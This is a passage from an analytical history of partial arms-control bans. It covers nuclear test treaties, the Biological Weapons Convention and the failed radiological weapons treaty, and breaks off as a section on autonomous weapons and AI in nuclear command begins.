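International lawyers usually discuss such gaps through the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule giving it jurisdiction, and Turkey argued that it had jurisdiction unless a rule prohibited it. The judges of the Permanent Court of International Justice split evenly in 1927, and their president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The judgment states that "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed."

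Many lawyers took this to mean that a state may do whatever international law does not forbid. That principle undermines the claim that the convention legitimized anything, although it seems to favour Mexico's reading. On the *Lotus* view, states were already free before 1976 to make rain over an enemy's roads, subject to the general law of war. The convention only took away part of that freedom, so a state that had never signed it would have at least as much freedom as one that had.

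Other lawyers reject the presumption. In 2010 the German judge Bruno Simma criticised the International Court of Justice for assuming that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit. He thought the law could also be neutral or deliberately silent about an act. His view fits partial bans well, since drafters often leave something out because they cannot agree on it.

Mexico's point about precedent is harder to dismiss. Customary law grows out of what states do and what they believe the law requires. If many governments accept a threshold, a lawyer can later cite it as evidence that they saw no legal duty below it. But another lawyer could cite the same treaty as evidence that governments increasingly disapproved of the whole practice. The International Court of Justice heard both kinds of argument in the 1990s, in a dispute about nuclear weapons.

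### The Court's reading of partial nuclear treaties

In 1993 the World Health Organization asked the Court whether using nuclear weapons would break international law, given their effects on health and the environment. Mexico argued in a written statement of June 1994 that it would. It reasoned that humanitarian law protects civilians in all circumstances and so allows no exception for military necessity. On this reasoning, states could not lawfully use nuclear weapons unless a rule explicitly permitted it.

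This is close to the reverse of Mexico's argument in 1976, when it treated the absence of a prohibition as a right to act. Now it treated the absence of a permission as a prohibition. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the earlier one was mainly a warning about how powerful states would use the text. Mexico's statement also drew on the Environmental Modification Convention, which Mexico had voted against and never joined. Mexico said the convention did not protect the environment sufficiently but did contain obligations aimed at preventing the kind of damage nuclear weapons would cause.

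The Court declined to answer the health organization because it thought the question was outside that body's work. On the same day, 8 July 1996, it gave an advisory opinion on a similar question from the General Assembly, which had asked whether international law "permitted" the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. Some governments objected to that word because it implied that a state needed permission, and they cited the *Lotus* judgment. Others replied that *Lotus*, which concerned a collision at sea, was a poor guide to nuclear war. The Court avoided this argument and did not have to decide who carried the burden of proof, because the nuclear states taking part had accepted, or had not disputed, that the law of armed conflict restricted them.

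The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from the partial nuclear treaties. Governments that thought nuclear weapons illegal argued that the 1963 test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of Antarctica and Latin America together showed that a complete prohibition was emerging. Their opponents answered that nobody would bother to regulate where states may keep or test a weapon if its use were already illegal. They also argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepts that five states possess nuclear weapons, and so recognizes that those states may use them in some circumstances.

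This second argument closely matches what Mexico had feared in 1976. Governments were using a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons to defend the possible use of the weapons it left in place.

On the Court's reading, a partial treaty neither permits nor forbids what it leaves out. It said the treaties on possession, deployment and testing showed growing concern about nuclear weapons and could be seen as "foreshadowing a future general prohibition", but did not themselves amount to one. The judges found unanimously that no treaty or custom specifically authorizes the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and by eleven votes to three that none comprehensively and universally prohibits it.

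The opinion still gives governments a legal reason to object to a gap in a treaty, as Mexico did in 1976, even when they cannot close it. When the Court considered the treaties on nuclear-free zones, it noted that the nuclear states had reserved the right to use their weapons in certain circumstances and that the other parties had not objected. It treated this as one reason for doubting that a general prohibition existed.

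The opinion also shows how much general rules can leave unsettled. The Court concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but that it could not say whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president's casting vote carried it. A specific ban would have settled the question for its parties. Pointing to other rules is a good answer to the claim that a partial ban permits what it leaves out, but a weaker answer to someone who wanted a complete ban.

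### Nuclear tests before and after 1963

Mexico made its practical claim on 9 November 1976, when it introduced its resolution (United Nations, *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, 1976). In the speech, which Juda quotes, its representative called partial bans an incentive to develop new weapons and said that the number of nuclear tests "grew dramatically" after the 1963 test ban.

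The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed that treaty on 5 August 1963. In the table, the first number in each pair is for tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water, and the second is for underground tests. Published counts differ slightly, partly because only some include safety experiments.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
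| 1957 | 27 / 5 | 16 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1958 | 62 / 15 | 34 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1959 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1960 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1961 | 0 / 10 | 58 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 1962 | 39 / 57 | 78 / 1 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 1963 | 4 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| 1964 | 0 / 45 | 0 / 9 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 3 | 1 / 0 |
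| 1965 | 0 / 38 | 0 / 14 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| 1966 | 0 / 48 | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 1 | 3 / 0 |
| 1967 | 0 / 42 | 0 / 17 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| 1968 | 0 / 56 | 0 / 17 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

Whether testing grew depends on which years are compared. The two superpowers carried out about 570 tests from 1945 to the end of 1963, or roughly 31 a year, and about 690 in the next 13 years, or 53 a year. Those figures support Mexico's position. But the superpowers never again tested as often as they had in 1962, when they held 175 tests, or even in 1958.

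Neither comparison is quite fair. The average before 1963 includes the early years, when the two countries had few bombs to test, and a moratorium that lasted from late 1958 until the Soviet Union broke it in September 1961. The figures for 1958 and 1962 are unusually high because governments hurried to test before a pause or to catch up after one. The last fairly ordinary year was 1957, with 32 American tests and 16 Soviet ones. From 1964 to 1968 the United States averaged 46 tests a year, more than 40 per cent above its 1957 total, and the Soviet Union averaged 15, almost the same as in 1957.

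The treaty probably did not cause the American increase. The United States held 57 underground tests in 1962 and 43 in 1963, so it was already testing underground at about the later rate before the treaty took effect in October 1963. But the Soviet Union, which had held only two underground tests before 1963, moved its whole programme underground after the treaty. The treaty therefore pushed Soviet research into the permitted environment, which fits Mexico's argument, but it is hard to see why the Soviet Union would have tested less if it could still have tested in the atmosphere.

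The best evidence for Mexico's view comes from the treaty's ratification in Washington. The Joint Chiefs of Staff would support the treaty only with safeguards, the first of which was a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests. President Kennedy assured the Senate that he would carry out the safeguards, and it approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The partial ban therefore came with a political promise to conduct the tests it still allowed. Without that promise, later presidents might have found it easier to cut the programme, though the weapons laboratories would still have wanted the tests.

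Weapons designers achieved a great deal with the underground tests, including developing warheads small enough for one missile to carry several. Without the treaty, they would presumably have tested these designs in the atmosphere. The armed forces also wanted to keep exploding nuclear weapons at high altitude to learn how the blast affected radars and incoming warheads, which mattered to anyone planning a missile defence, but the treaty prohibited this. The numbers therefore don't justify the word "incentive". The ban moved research underground, and in the United States it also helped to protect the underground programme from cuts.

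### Fallout and public pressure

A defender of the 1963 treaty can reply that it was meant to reduce radioactive fallout, and that fallout did decline. According to a United Nations summary of a First Committee debate held before the treaty, one delegate urged an immediate halt to all tests that produced fallout. He noted that all foods and human bodies already contained radioactive material from tests. He wanted to end underground tests too, but saw them as a different kind of problem because they might be preparations for war but did not actually violate other countries' sovereignty.

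The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimated that the average yearly dose from fallout peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, about 5 per cent of natural background radiation. By 2000 it had dropped to around 0.005 millisieverts. The treaty was only partly responsible for the drop, because both powers had finished their large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, but they would probably have started new ones without it. Some underground explosions still leaked radioactive material, and the two powers accused each other of letting it cross their borders.

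France and China rejected the treaty and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and France announced the next year that it would move its tests underground. The treaty may have made France's atmospheric tests harder to defend, even though France had never signed it. Mexico's account leaves out the possibility that a partial ban can put pressure on states that continue the banned practice.

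Less fallout also meant less protest. Strontium in milk had worried parents who took no interest in missile policy, and an explosion far below the Nevada desert worried them much less. In a 1984 article, the historian Paul Boyer described how American activism against nuclear weapons gave way to apathy after 1963. He gave several reasons, including the Vietnam War and an illusion that the danger had diminished. If the treaty contributed to that illusion, it made a complete ban harder to get, an effect that test counts cannot measure. This version of Mexico's claim seems more plausible than the one about incentives.

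The gaps in the partial treaty do not mean that governments should have refused it. Negotiations for a complete ban had already stalled over inspections, and nobody can show that a few more years of fallout would have brought Washington and Moscow to agree. Parents would have been right to object if governments had used their children's exposure to fallout as leverage.

### The 150-kiloton limit of 1974

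The next treaty on testing, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, forbids underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed it on 3 July 1974. The two countries negotiated it between themselves and did not offer it to others to sign.

Negotiators took about three weeks to write the text, leaving the yield limit blank. The American military reportedly wanted 600 kilotons. Soviet defence agencies had in mind a yearly allowance that included one or two explosions of over a megaton. Kissinger and Gromyko settled on 200 kilotons, and at the summit Nixon proposed lowering it to 150. Brezhnev agreed, over Gromyko's objection that the Americans had already accepted the higher figure.

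Most tests were already below the treaty's limit of 150 kilotons. By one later count, seven American and 18 Soviet tests exceeded it from 1969 to 1973. The United States held about 160 tests in those years and the Soviet Union about 99, so the treaty would have allowed roughly 96 per cent of American tests and 82 per cent of Soviet ones. Both countries had also largely finished developing their most powerful warheads. Marín Bosch's description of powers that ban what they no longer need fits this treaty better than it fits the Seabed Treaty.

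But the charge does not fit perfectly. The limit was not to apply until 31 March 1976, and the United States carried out about ten tests above it in the ten months before. That hurry suggests the weapons laboratories still found large tests useful. After the deadline, they avoided much of the limit's effect by testing bigger warheads at reduced power. The American W88, a submarine warhead of around 475 kilotons, entered service long after the limit took effect.

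In his speech answering Mexico, Martin also defended the 150-kiloton limit. According to the Department of State Bulletin, he said that it placed "significant restraints" on both countries, and that the treaty committed them to keep negotiating towards an end to all weapon tests. The treaty modestly restrained the size of tests but did not limit their number. The Soviet Union held 21 tests in 1976 and 31 in each of 1978 and 1979, while the annual American total stayed close to 20 for a few years.

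The treaty did not cover nuclear explosions for digging canals or stimulating gas fields, which the Soviet Union still wanted. This was a potentially serious gap, because nobody can tell such an explosion from a weapon test. A second treaty, signed in May 1976, closed the gap by applying the 150-kiloton limit to each peaceful explosion. It allowed groups of explosions with a combined yield of up to 1.5 megatons, but gave the other side the right to send observers whenever the total exceeded 150 kilotons.

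Those observers are probably the best argument for moving step by step. In 1963 the two powers could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year, but 13 years later they agreed in a narrow treaty to accept foreign technicians at an explosion. In 1988 American and Soviet teams measured explosions at each other's test sites, and new verification rules persuaded the Senate to approve both treaties in 1990. But the limit that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in 1974 took 16 years to enter into force, although both governments said they were observing it.

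### From partial bans to the 1996 treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a complete test ban in 1977. They agreed on many points, including inspections in principle, but the talks stopped in 1980, and the Reagan administration decided in 1982 not to resume them. The Soviet Union paused its own tests from August 1985 to February 1987. The United States did not join the pause and held 14 tests in 1986.

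Mexico then tried to extend the 1963 treaty's ban to underground tests, proposing an amendment with Indonesia, Peru, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Yugoslavia. The treaty obliges its depositaries to call a conference if a third of the parties want to consider an amendment, and the six countries gathered enough support to force a conference in New York in January 1991. But an amendment needed the consent of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain as well as a majority of all the parties, and the United States and Britain were opposed. The conference voted 74 to 2, with 19 abstentions, to have its president continue consultations, and did not amend the treaty.

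Mexico found this partial ban useful enough to build on, which is difficult to explain if such bans are dead ends, as critics say. But the original sponsors kept a veto over the next step after promising in the preamble to seek it, and defenders of partial bans have to explain why.

The superpowers stopped testing before they agreed to a complete ban. The Soviet Union's last test was in October 1990 and the American one in September 1992, shortly before a congressional moratorium became law. Negotiations on a treaty opened in Geneva in 1994, in a committee first chaired by Marín Bosch. The nuclear powers again wanted a threshold. Pentagon officials, for example, wanted to keep the right to conduct explosions of up to 500 tons. Many other governments objected, and in August 1995 President Clinton backed a ban on nuclear explosions of any size.

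That decision gave up something American weapons officials had asked for, the small tests. But the ban came when the powers had the least need for most other underground tests, because they had decades of data and increasingly good computer simulations. France and China each finished a last series of tests in 1996 and then signed. The United States and the Soviet Union had held nearly 1,200 tests from 1964 until they stopped, about two-thirds of all their tests since 1945.

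The General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India voted against it, partly because it did not commit the nuclear powers to a timetable for disarmament. India also complained that the treaty banned only explosions and left advanced states free to improve their weapons in laboratories and on computers. Mexico had made much the same objection to the partial ban of 1963. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. The treaty has not entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, and several of them, including India, Pakistan, China and the United States, have not ratified it.

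## The Biological Weapons Convention and the radiological weapons treaty that failed

Like the 1963 test ban, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was a partial ban that committed its parties to keep negotiating. It outlawed germ weapons and left chemical weapons to further talks, and diplomats finished a chemical ban twenty years later. In 1979 the superpowers proposed a treaty against radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Other states held out for a wider text, and there is still no treaty.

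### Separating germs from gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids states to use chemical or biological weapons in war but lets them make and keep both. According to a United Nations legal history, Poland suggested adding biological warfare to what had been a ban on gas. For the next four decades, diplomats generally treated the two kinds of weapon together.

In a 1968 working paper, which UNODA describes, Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons before chemical weapons, and it followed with a draft convention in 1969. Few armies relied on biological weapons, so governments might give them up without the strict inspections that a ban on chemical weapons would need.

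On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of American stocks and confined research to defence. The weapons worked. Trials at sea in the 1960s had shown that a single aircraft could spread germs over a very large area, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to retaliate with them. But biological weapons were of limited military use because they depended on the wind and took days to act. Nixon's advisers also saw that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would help poorer countries more than it helped the United States, which already had nuclear weapons.

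Nixon kept the American stockpile of chemical weapons as a deterrent and exempted the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. Treating biological and chemical weapons separately therefore suited the United States, and Marín Bosch's remark that the powers ban what they have already renounced is true of the American side of this treaty.

In August 1970 twelve nonaligned members of the Geneva committee, including Sweden and Mexico, asked it to keep treating chemical and biological weapons together. Chemical weapons were the kind that armies kept in quantity and sometimes used, as Egypt had in Yemen a few years earlier. Critics of separation feared that banning only biological weapons would reduce the pressure on governments to give up chemical ones. The United States had still not ratified the 1925 protocol. In a May 1971 letter to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist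 who had campaigned against biological weapons, Mexico's delegation to the disarmament conference (1971) said it hoped the United States would soon do so.

The Soviet Union and its allies had also opposed separation. On 30 March 1971 they reversed their position and submitted the *Communist Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971), which covered only biological weapons and toxins, the poisons that living things produce. As in the seabed negotiations, the Soviet Union had dropped a broad proposal for the narrower one that Washington preferred.

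The two powers presented their joint draft on 5 August. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972*, notes that the American and Soviet-bloc versions were identical except for the title. The committee finished work on 28 September, and the General Assembly commended the convention in December by 110 votes to none. It took effect on 26 March 1975, after 22 states had ratified it, including the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, according to the ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention*.

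Article I forbids parties to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs and toxins in types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It has no threshold clause like the one the two powers later put in the environmental convention. Parties had nine months to destroy their weapons or divert them to peaceful use. The British draft had also banned the use of biological weapons, but the joint draft left that to the 1925 protocol.

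### Article IX and the chemical ban

The two powers had already put the promise about chemical weapons in their joint draft, so the critics did not win it by amending that draft. Edmund Muskie, who chaired the Senate's arms control subcommittee, welcomed the promise the next day. Muskie (1971) pointed out in *Ban on Biological Weapons* that what was then Article VIII obliged each party to negotiate in good faith. The British draft had contained a vaguer promise. The two powers probably included theirs because so many states had objected to separation, so the critics deserve some of the credit.

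Article IX of the final text states "the recognized objective of effective prohibition of chemical weapons" and commits the parties to continue negotiating toward an early agreement. A later article requires the review conference to examine whether those negotiations are making progress.

Mexico wanted something firmer, and on 12 November 1971 it proposed an additional article, which the UN General Assembly's First Committee (1971) printed in its report. Until states agreed on a chemical ban, the article would have required parties to refrain from developing, producing or stockpiling any more of the deadliest chemical agents that had no peaceful use. The General Assembly left the convention unchanged and instead passed a non-binding resolution urging all states to do this.

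This refusal mattered because Mexico's article would have forbidden both an American and a Soviet chemical weapons programme. The United States stopped making chemical weapons in 1969 but began producing a new kind of nerve-gas shell in 1987. Soviet chemists spent much of the 1970s and 1980s developing the nerve agents known as novichoks, though the Soviet record on biological weapons gives little reason to think that Moscow would have obeyed the article.

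The Geneva conference finally completed the Chemical Weapons Convention on 3 September 1992, according to the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will. The convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997.

Article IX contributed only modestly to this, by keeping the subject on the agenda and giving other governments grounds for complaint. Events in the 1980s contributed more. Iraq gassed Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians, and in 1987 the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspections on demand. Even then the United States wanted to keep 2 per cent of its stocks until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined. It dropped that condition in May 1991, after the Gulf War and many objections from other governments.

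The Chemical Weapons Convention made both powers give up large stockpiles they already owned. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 28,000. International inspectors checked the destruction of both stockpiles, which Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. No joint draft of the 1960s or 1970s had required anything close to this. The whole Geneva conference, not just the two powers, negotiated the convention, although agreements between Washington and Moscow on destroying their stocks made the negotiations much easier.

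As the critics had said it would, banning only biological weapons left the powers with their chemical weapons for about twenty years. If the critics also thought it would make a chemical ban impossible, they were wrong. It is less clear whether refusing to separate the two would have brought the chemical ban sooner. The main obstacle was inspection, which the Soviet Union would not accept until the late 1980s, so holding out for a combined treaty might well have delayed the biological ban until then too.

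### The weapon one drafter wanted

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and then greatly expanded the programme it had agreed to end. Within about two years, its leaders had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to make vaccines and other civilian products but worked largely for the military. At the programme's height, Biopreparat and the armed forces' own laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later described work on antibiotic-resistant plague and on smallpox for delivery by missile.

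In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Meselson at first found that explanation plausible, but in 1992 he led a team to the city. The team mapped where the victims had been on a single day and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. President Boris Yeltsin had by then acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme and ordered an end to it. The United States has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

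The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's two drafters, wanted biological weapons enough to spend heavily on them, break the treaty and lie about it for nearly two decades. This is difficult to reconcile with the claim that the superpowers banned only what neither wanted. The Soviet Union seems to have done this mainly because new methods of altering genes promised better weapons and because many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were also cheating.

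A critic can correctly reply that the Soviet Union still gave up nothing, because it never stopped its biological weapons program. But this differs from Marín Bosch and Myrdal's main complaint, which was that the two powers chose an unimportant subject. The convention's subject was important, but it had no means of enforcing its ban. Wider scope would not have fixed that, because the Soviet Union could also have hidden chemical weapons if the convention had covered them in 1972 on the same terms.

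The case also makes it harder to judge other treaties by whether the powers insisted on inspection. Their willingness to do without it in the Outer Space Treaty suggested that neither wanted bombs in orbit. In the biological convention, the United States could do without inspection because it thought the weapons had little military value and had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union had a different reason to prefer a treaty without inspectors, who might have exposed its secret weapons programme. Anyone judging from public information in 1975 would have wrongly concluded that neither power cared much about germ weapons.

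### What inspection might have caught

The convention has the same complaints procedure as the later joint draft on environmental warfare, so the Soviet Union could veto an investigation. Sweden's objection to that veto was probably the most useful one anyone raised. But a better procedure would still have needed evidence, and Western governments had little until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain.

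Inspectors would have had a difficult job, because the tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon, a laboratory can destroy its cultures in hours, and a small stock is enough to start again. But the Soviet programme was very large, and some things at its sites were hard to explain away. British and American experts who visited four of the sites in January 1991 saw chambers built for explosive tests of aerosols and far more capacity than the stated purposes required, even though their hosts had prepared for the visit and tried to conceal the work. However, the visitors had Pasechnik's information to guide them, which ordinary inspectors would have lacked.

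The convention has never had its own inspectors, though governments later tried to strengthen it. In September 1994 a special conference of the parties agreed on a mandate to negotiate stronger rules, which Dando and Whitby (2025) quote in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and companies' secrets. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution on strengthening the convention, including by setting up a specialized body.

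Inspection does not guarantee compliance, either. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate, but in 2018 somebody used a novichok nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Even so, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of tens of thousands of tonnes of declared chemical agents, and nobody can give a comparable figure for Soviet germ weapons.

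### The radiological proposal of 1979

In July 1979, three months after the accident at Sverdlovsk, the Soviet Union and the United States proposed a ban on radiological weapons, another kind of weapon of mass destruction. They submitted the main elements of a treaty in two matching documents to the Committee on Disarmament, as the Geneva committee was then called. The Soviet delegate, Viktor Issraelyan, introduced the proposal at the committee's 40th plenary meeting and referred to that summer's summit between Leonid Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter.

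The proposal would have banned developing, producing, stockpiling and using radiological weapons. It defined them as devices, other than nuclear explosives, specifically designed to injure people or cause damage by scattering radioactive material. That autumn the two powers also sponsored a General Assembly resolution, *Conclusion of an international convention prohibiting the development, production, stockpiling and use* (1979).

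Ten years earlier, in 1969, the Assembly had acted on a Maltese initiative and invited the Geneva committee to consider both radiological warfare and nuclear weapons with enhanced radiation effects (Zaleski, 2023, *New Types and Systems of WMD*). The joint proposal covered radiological warfare but excluded all nuclear weapons. A Dutch working paper had found in 1970 that radiological warfare was possible in theory but seemed to have little or no practical importance.

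Critics in Geneva made much the same charge in 1979 and 1980, when they objected that no such weapon existed. They were right about the arsenals of the time, but the United States had carried out dozens of field tests around 1950 before losing interest, and Iraq later tested a radiological bomb in 1987 and abandoned it. Such weapons are impractical because material radioactive enough to stop an enemy quickly is also very dangerous to the people who have to prepare and deliver it, and much of it decays in storage. Less radioactive material is easier to handle but may take years to harm anyone.

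The charge of emptiness fits the radiological weapons draft better than any other joint draft. Neither power had or wanted a programme, and there was no sign of a general who objected and listed future systems. Even the case for a preventive ban was weaker than it had been for the seabed, because both powers had already tried or studied radiological weapons and lost interest.

### Sweden's amendment and the link to nuclear weapons

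In 1980 Sweden argued that nobody could realistically assemble enough radioactive material for a weapon that would contaminate a large area, but that reactors, reprocessing plants and waste stores already held that much. An army could release the material by bombing these sites. Sweden therefore tried to give the treaty a purpose by proposing that it forbid attacks on nuclear facilities.

The argument became more urgent on 7 June 1981, when Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. The reactor contained no fuel, so there was no major release of radioactive material. The 1977 Protocol on the victims of armed conflict already restricted attacks on nuclear power stations, but it made exceptions and did not specifically mention reprocessing plants, waste stores or research reactors.

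The sponsors of the 1979 proposal wanted to keep attacks on nuclear facilities out of their treaty. They could fairly say that the subject belonged with the laws of war and would take much longer to negotiate. In the 1980s the negotiators discussed radiological weapons and attacks on nuclear facilities in separate groups but could not agree on whether one treaty should cover both. They also disagreed about which facilities to protect, particularly whether to include military ones. A reactor that makes plutonium for bombs is an obvious target in war, and an attack on it would release just as much radiation as an attack on a civilian reactor.

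Nonaligned states had a different objection, which was that the definition excluded nuclear explosives, even though these spread radioactive material more effectively than any radiological weapon could. A treaty that banned radiological weapons but exempted nuclear explosives might seem to accept nuclear weapons. Mexico had drawn the same inference from the environmental convention's threshold. The nonaligned states asked for a binding commitment to negotiate on nuclear disarmament, but Western nuclear powers would not put one in a treaty on another subject.

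Critics could point to priorities that the powers themselves had accepted. In 1978 the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament called for a convention on radiological weapons but gave first priority to nuclear weapons, according to *United Nations Special Session On Disarmament*, a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors. Early in 1980 the Group of 21, the nonaligned and neutral members of the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, asked the committee for five working groups, including one on a nuclear test ban and one on radiological weapons. The committee set up all of them except the test-ban group, which was not created until 1982. This is better evidence for the complaint about lost time than anything in the seabed talks, because the nonaligned states had asked for groups on both subjects at once and at first got only the one on the minor subject.

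The talks on radiological weapons continued almost every year until 1992 and then lapsed. The negotiators never settled the arguments about facilities and nuclear disarmament, and the sponsors had little reason to make concessions for a treaty that would not improve their own security. In 1988 India and Pakistan adopted part of Sweden's idea in a bilateral agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They exchange lists of these installations every January.

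### The General Assembly's return to the subject

In 2023 the United States revived the subject at the UN General Assembly. The Assembly's *Radiological weapons* (2023) calls on states not to use, develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but it asks the Geneva conference to negotiate, "as an initial step", a ban only on their use.

The requested treaty is therefore narrower than the superpowers' proposal of 1979. The table compares it with the earlier texts.

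| Text | Weapons | Making and keeping | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Chemical and biological | Not banned | Banned |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological and toxin | Banned | Left to the 1925 protocol |
| Joint proposal, 1979 | Radiological | Banned | Banned |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Chemical | Banned | Banned |
| Treaty requested in 2023 | Radiological | Left for later | Banned |

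The old argument resumed, but the sides had changed. The United Nations' *First Committee Chair, Concluding Session, Says World without Bedrock Treaties Banning Weapons*, a summary of the debate, reports that Iran proposed amendments to restore the ban on development, production and stockpiling, and objected to a "partial or reductionist approach". Latvia, speaking for a group of sponsors, said that a ban on use would avoid the complexities of a broader negotiation. Hospitals and factories hold radioactive material, so a ban on possession would depend on proving what the holder meant to do with it.

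Sweden, which had once held out for a wider treaty, joined a Nordic statement against Iran's amendments. The Soviet Union had helped write the 1979 proposal, but Russia voted against the resolution and accused the United States of trying to impose its initiative on the Geneva conference. Egypt abstained. It said nobody was known to have used radiological weapons in a military confrontation, and it found it hard to support a ban on their use while the nuclear powers refused to ban the use of nuclear weapons. Mexico voted in favour but wanted a broad treaty, and did not see a solution in returning the matter to a conference that had failed for 25 years.

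The committee rejected Iran's amendments by 60 votes to 15, with 78 abstentions, so more states abstained than voted for either the narrow or the wide version. The committee approved the resolution by 159 to 5, with 13 abstentions. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 4 December 2023 by 164 to 4, again with 13 abstentions.

The Assembly had sent its request to the Geneva conference, which could hardly act on it. The conference works by consensus, and UNODA reports that it again failed to agree on a programme of work in 2023. It had discussed radiological weapons in 2022, in a subsidiary body led by a Belarusian diplomat. That body's mandate, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), also covered new weapons of mass destruction, a comprehensive disarmament programme and transparency in armaments. The negotiations the Assembly wanted did not begin in 2024.

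The First Committee did not follow up its request. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) and *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) list no resolution on radiological weapons. The agenda that the Conference on Disarmament (2026) adopted for its 2026 session still includes an item on these weapons, but there is no treaty.

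### Accepting a narrow text or holding out

A simple comparison suggests that accepting the narrow treaty worked better. The states that objected to dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones still accepted the Biological Weapons Convention, with its promise of further negotiations on chemical weapons, and they eventually got a chemical weapons ban with inspections. In the radiological talks, critics held out for protection of nuclear facilities and a commitment on nuclear weapons. They got neither, and the proposed ban on radiological weapons was never adopted.

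But the two subjects were too different for the comparison to prove much. Chemical weapons had killed people in living memory and did so again in the 1980s, which gave governments strong reasons to ban them regardless of Article IX. Radiological weapons had not been used in war, so a deadlock embarrassed nobody. The Seabed Treaty also contained a binding promise of further talks, but those talks produced nothing. A promise seems to help when later events make governments want to keep it, and nobody could have known in 1971 that this would happen with Article IX.

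Sweden's insistence on its amendment also did less harm than the treaty's failure suggests. Even without the ban proposed in 1979, no state is known to have put radiological weapons into service. Sweden's amendment dealt with attacks on nuclear facilities, which armies do carry out. Russian forces shelled and seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in March 2022, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Sweden could reasonably have thought a treaty without its amendment hardly worth having.

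The two cases show that a narrow ban does not always prevent a wider one, that a state can badly want a weapon it has helped to ban, and that refusing a narrow text does not necessarily produce a better offer. A radiological treaty, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, mattered so little to Washington and Moscow that they could let it fail.

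## Autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command

No two powers have yet jointly drafted a treaty on military AI, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on seabed weapons and environmental warfare. But leading powers have proposed or stated two red lines (AI capabilities, uses or behaviours that an agreement would forbid outright). China has offered to ban one kind of autonomous weapon, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Mexico and many other states have asked for much wider limits on both subjects.

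An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. These talks are separate from the Conference on Disarmament, the successor to the old Geneva committee. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement.

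### China's five conditions

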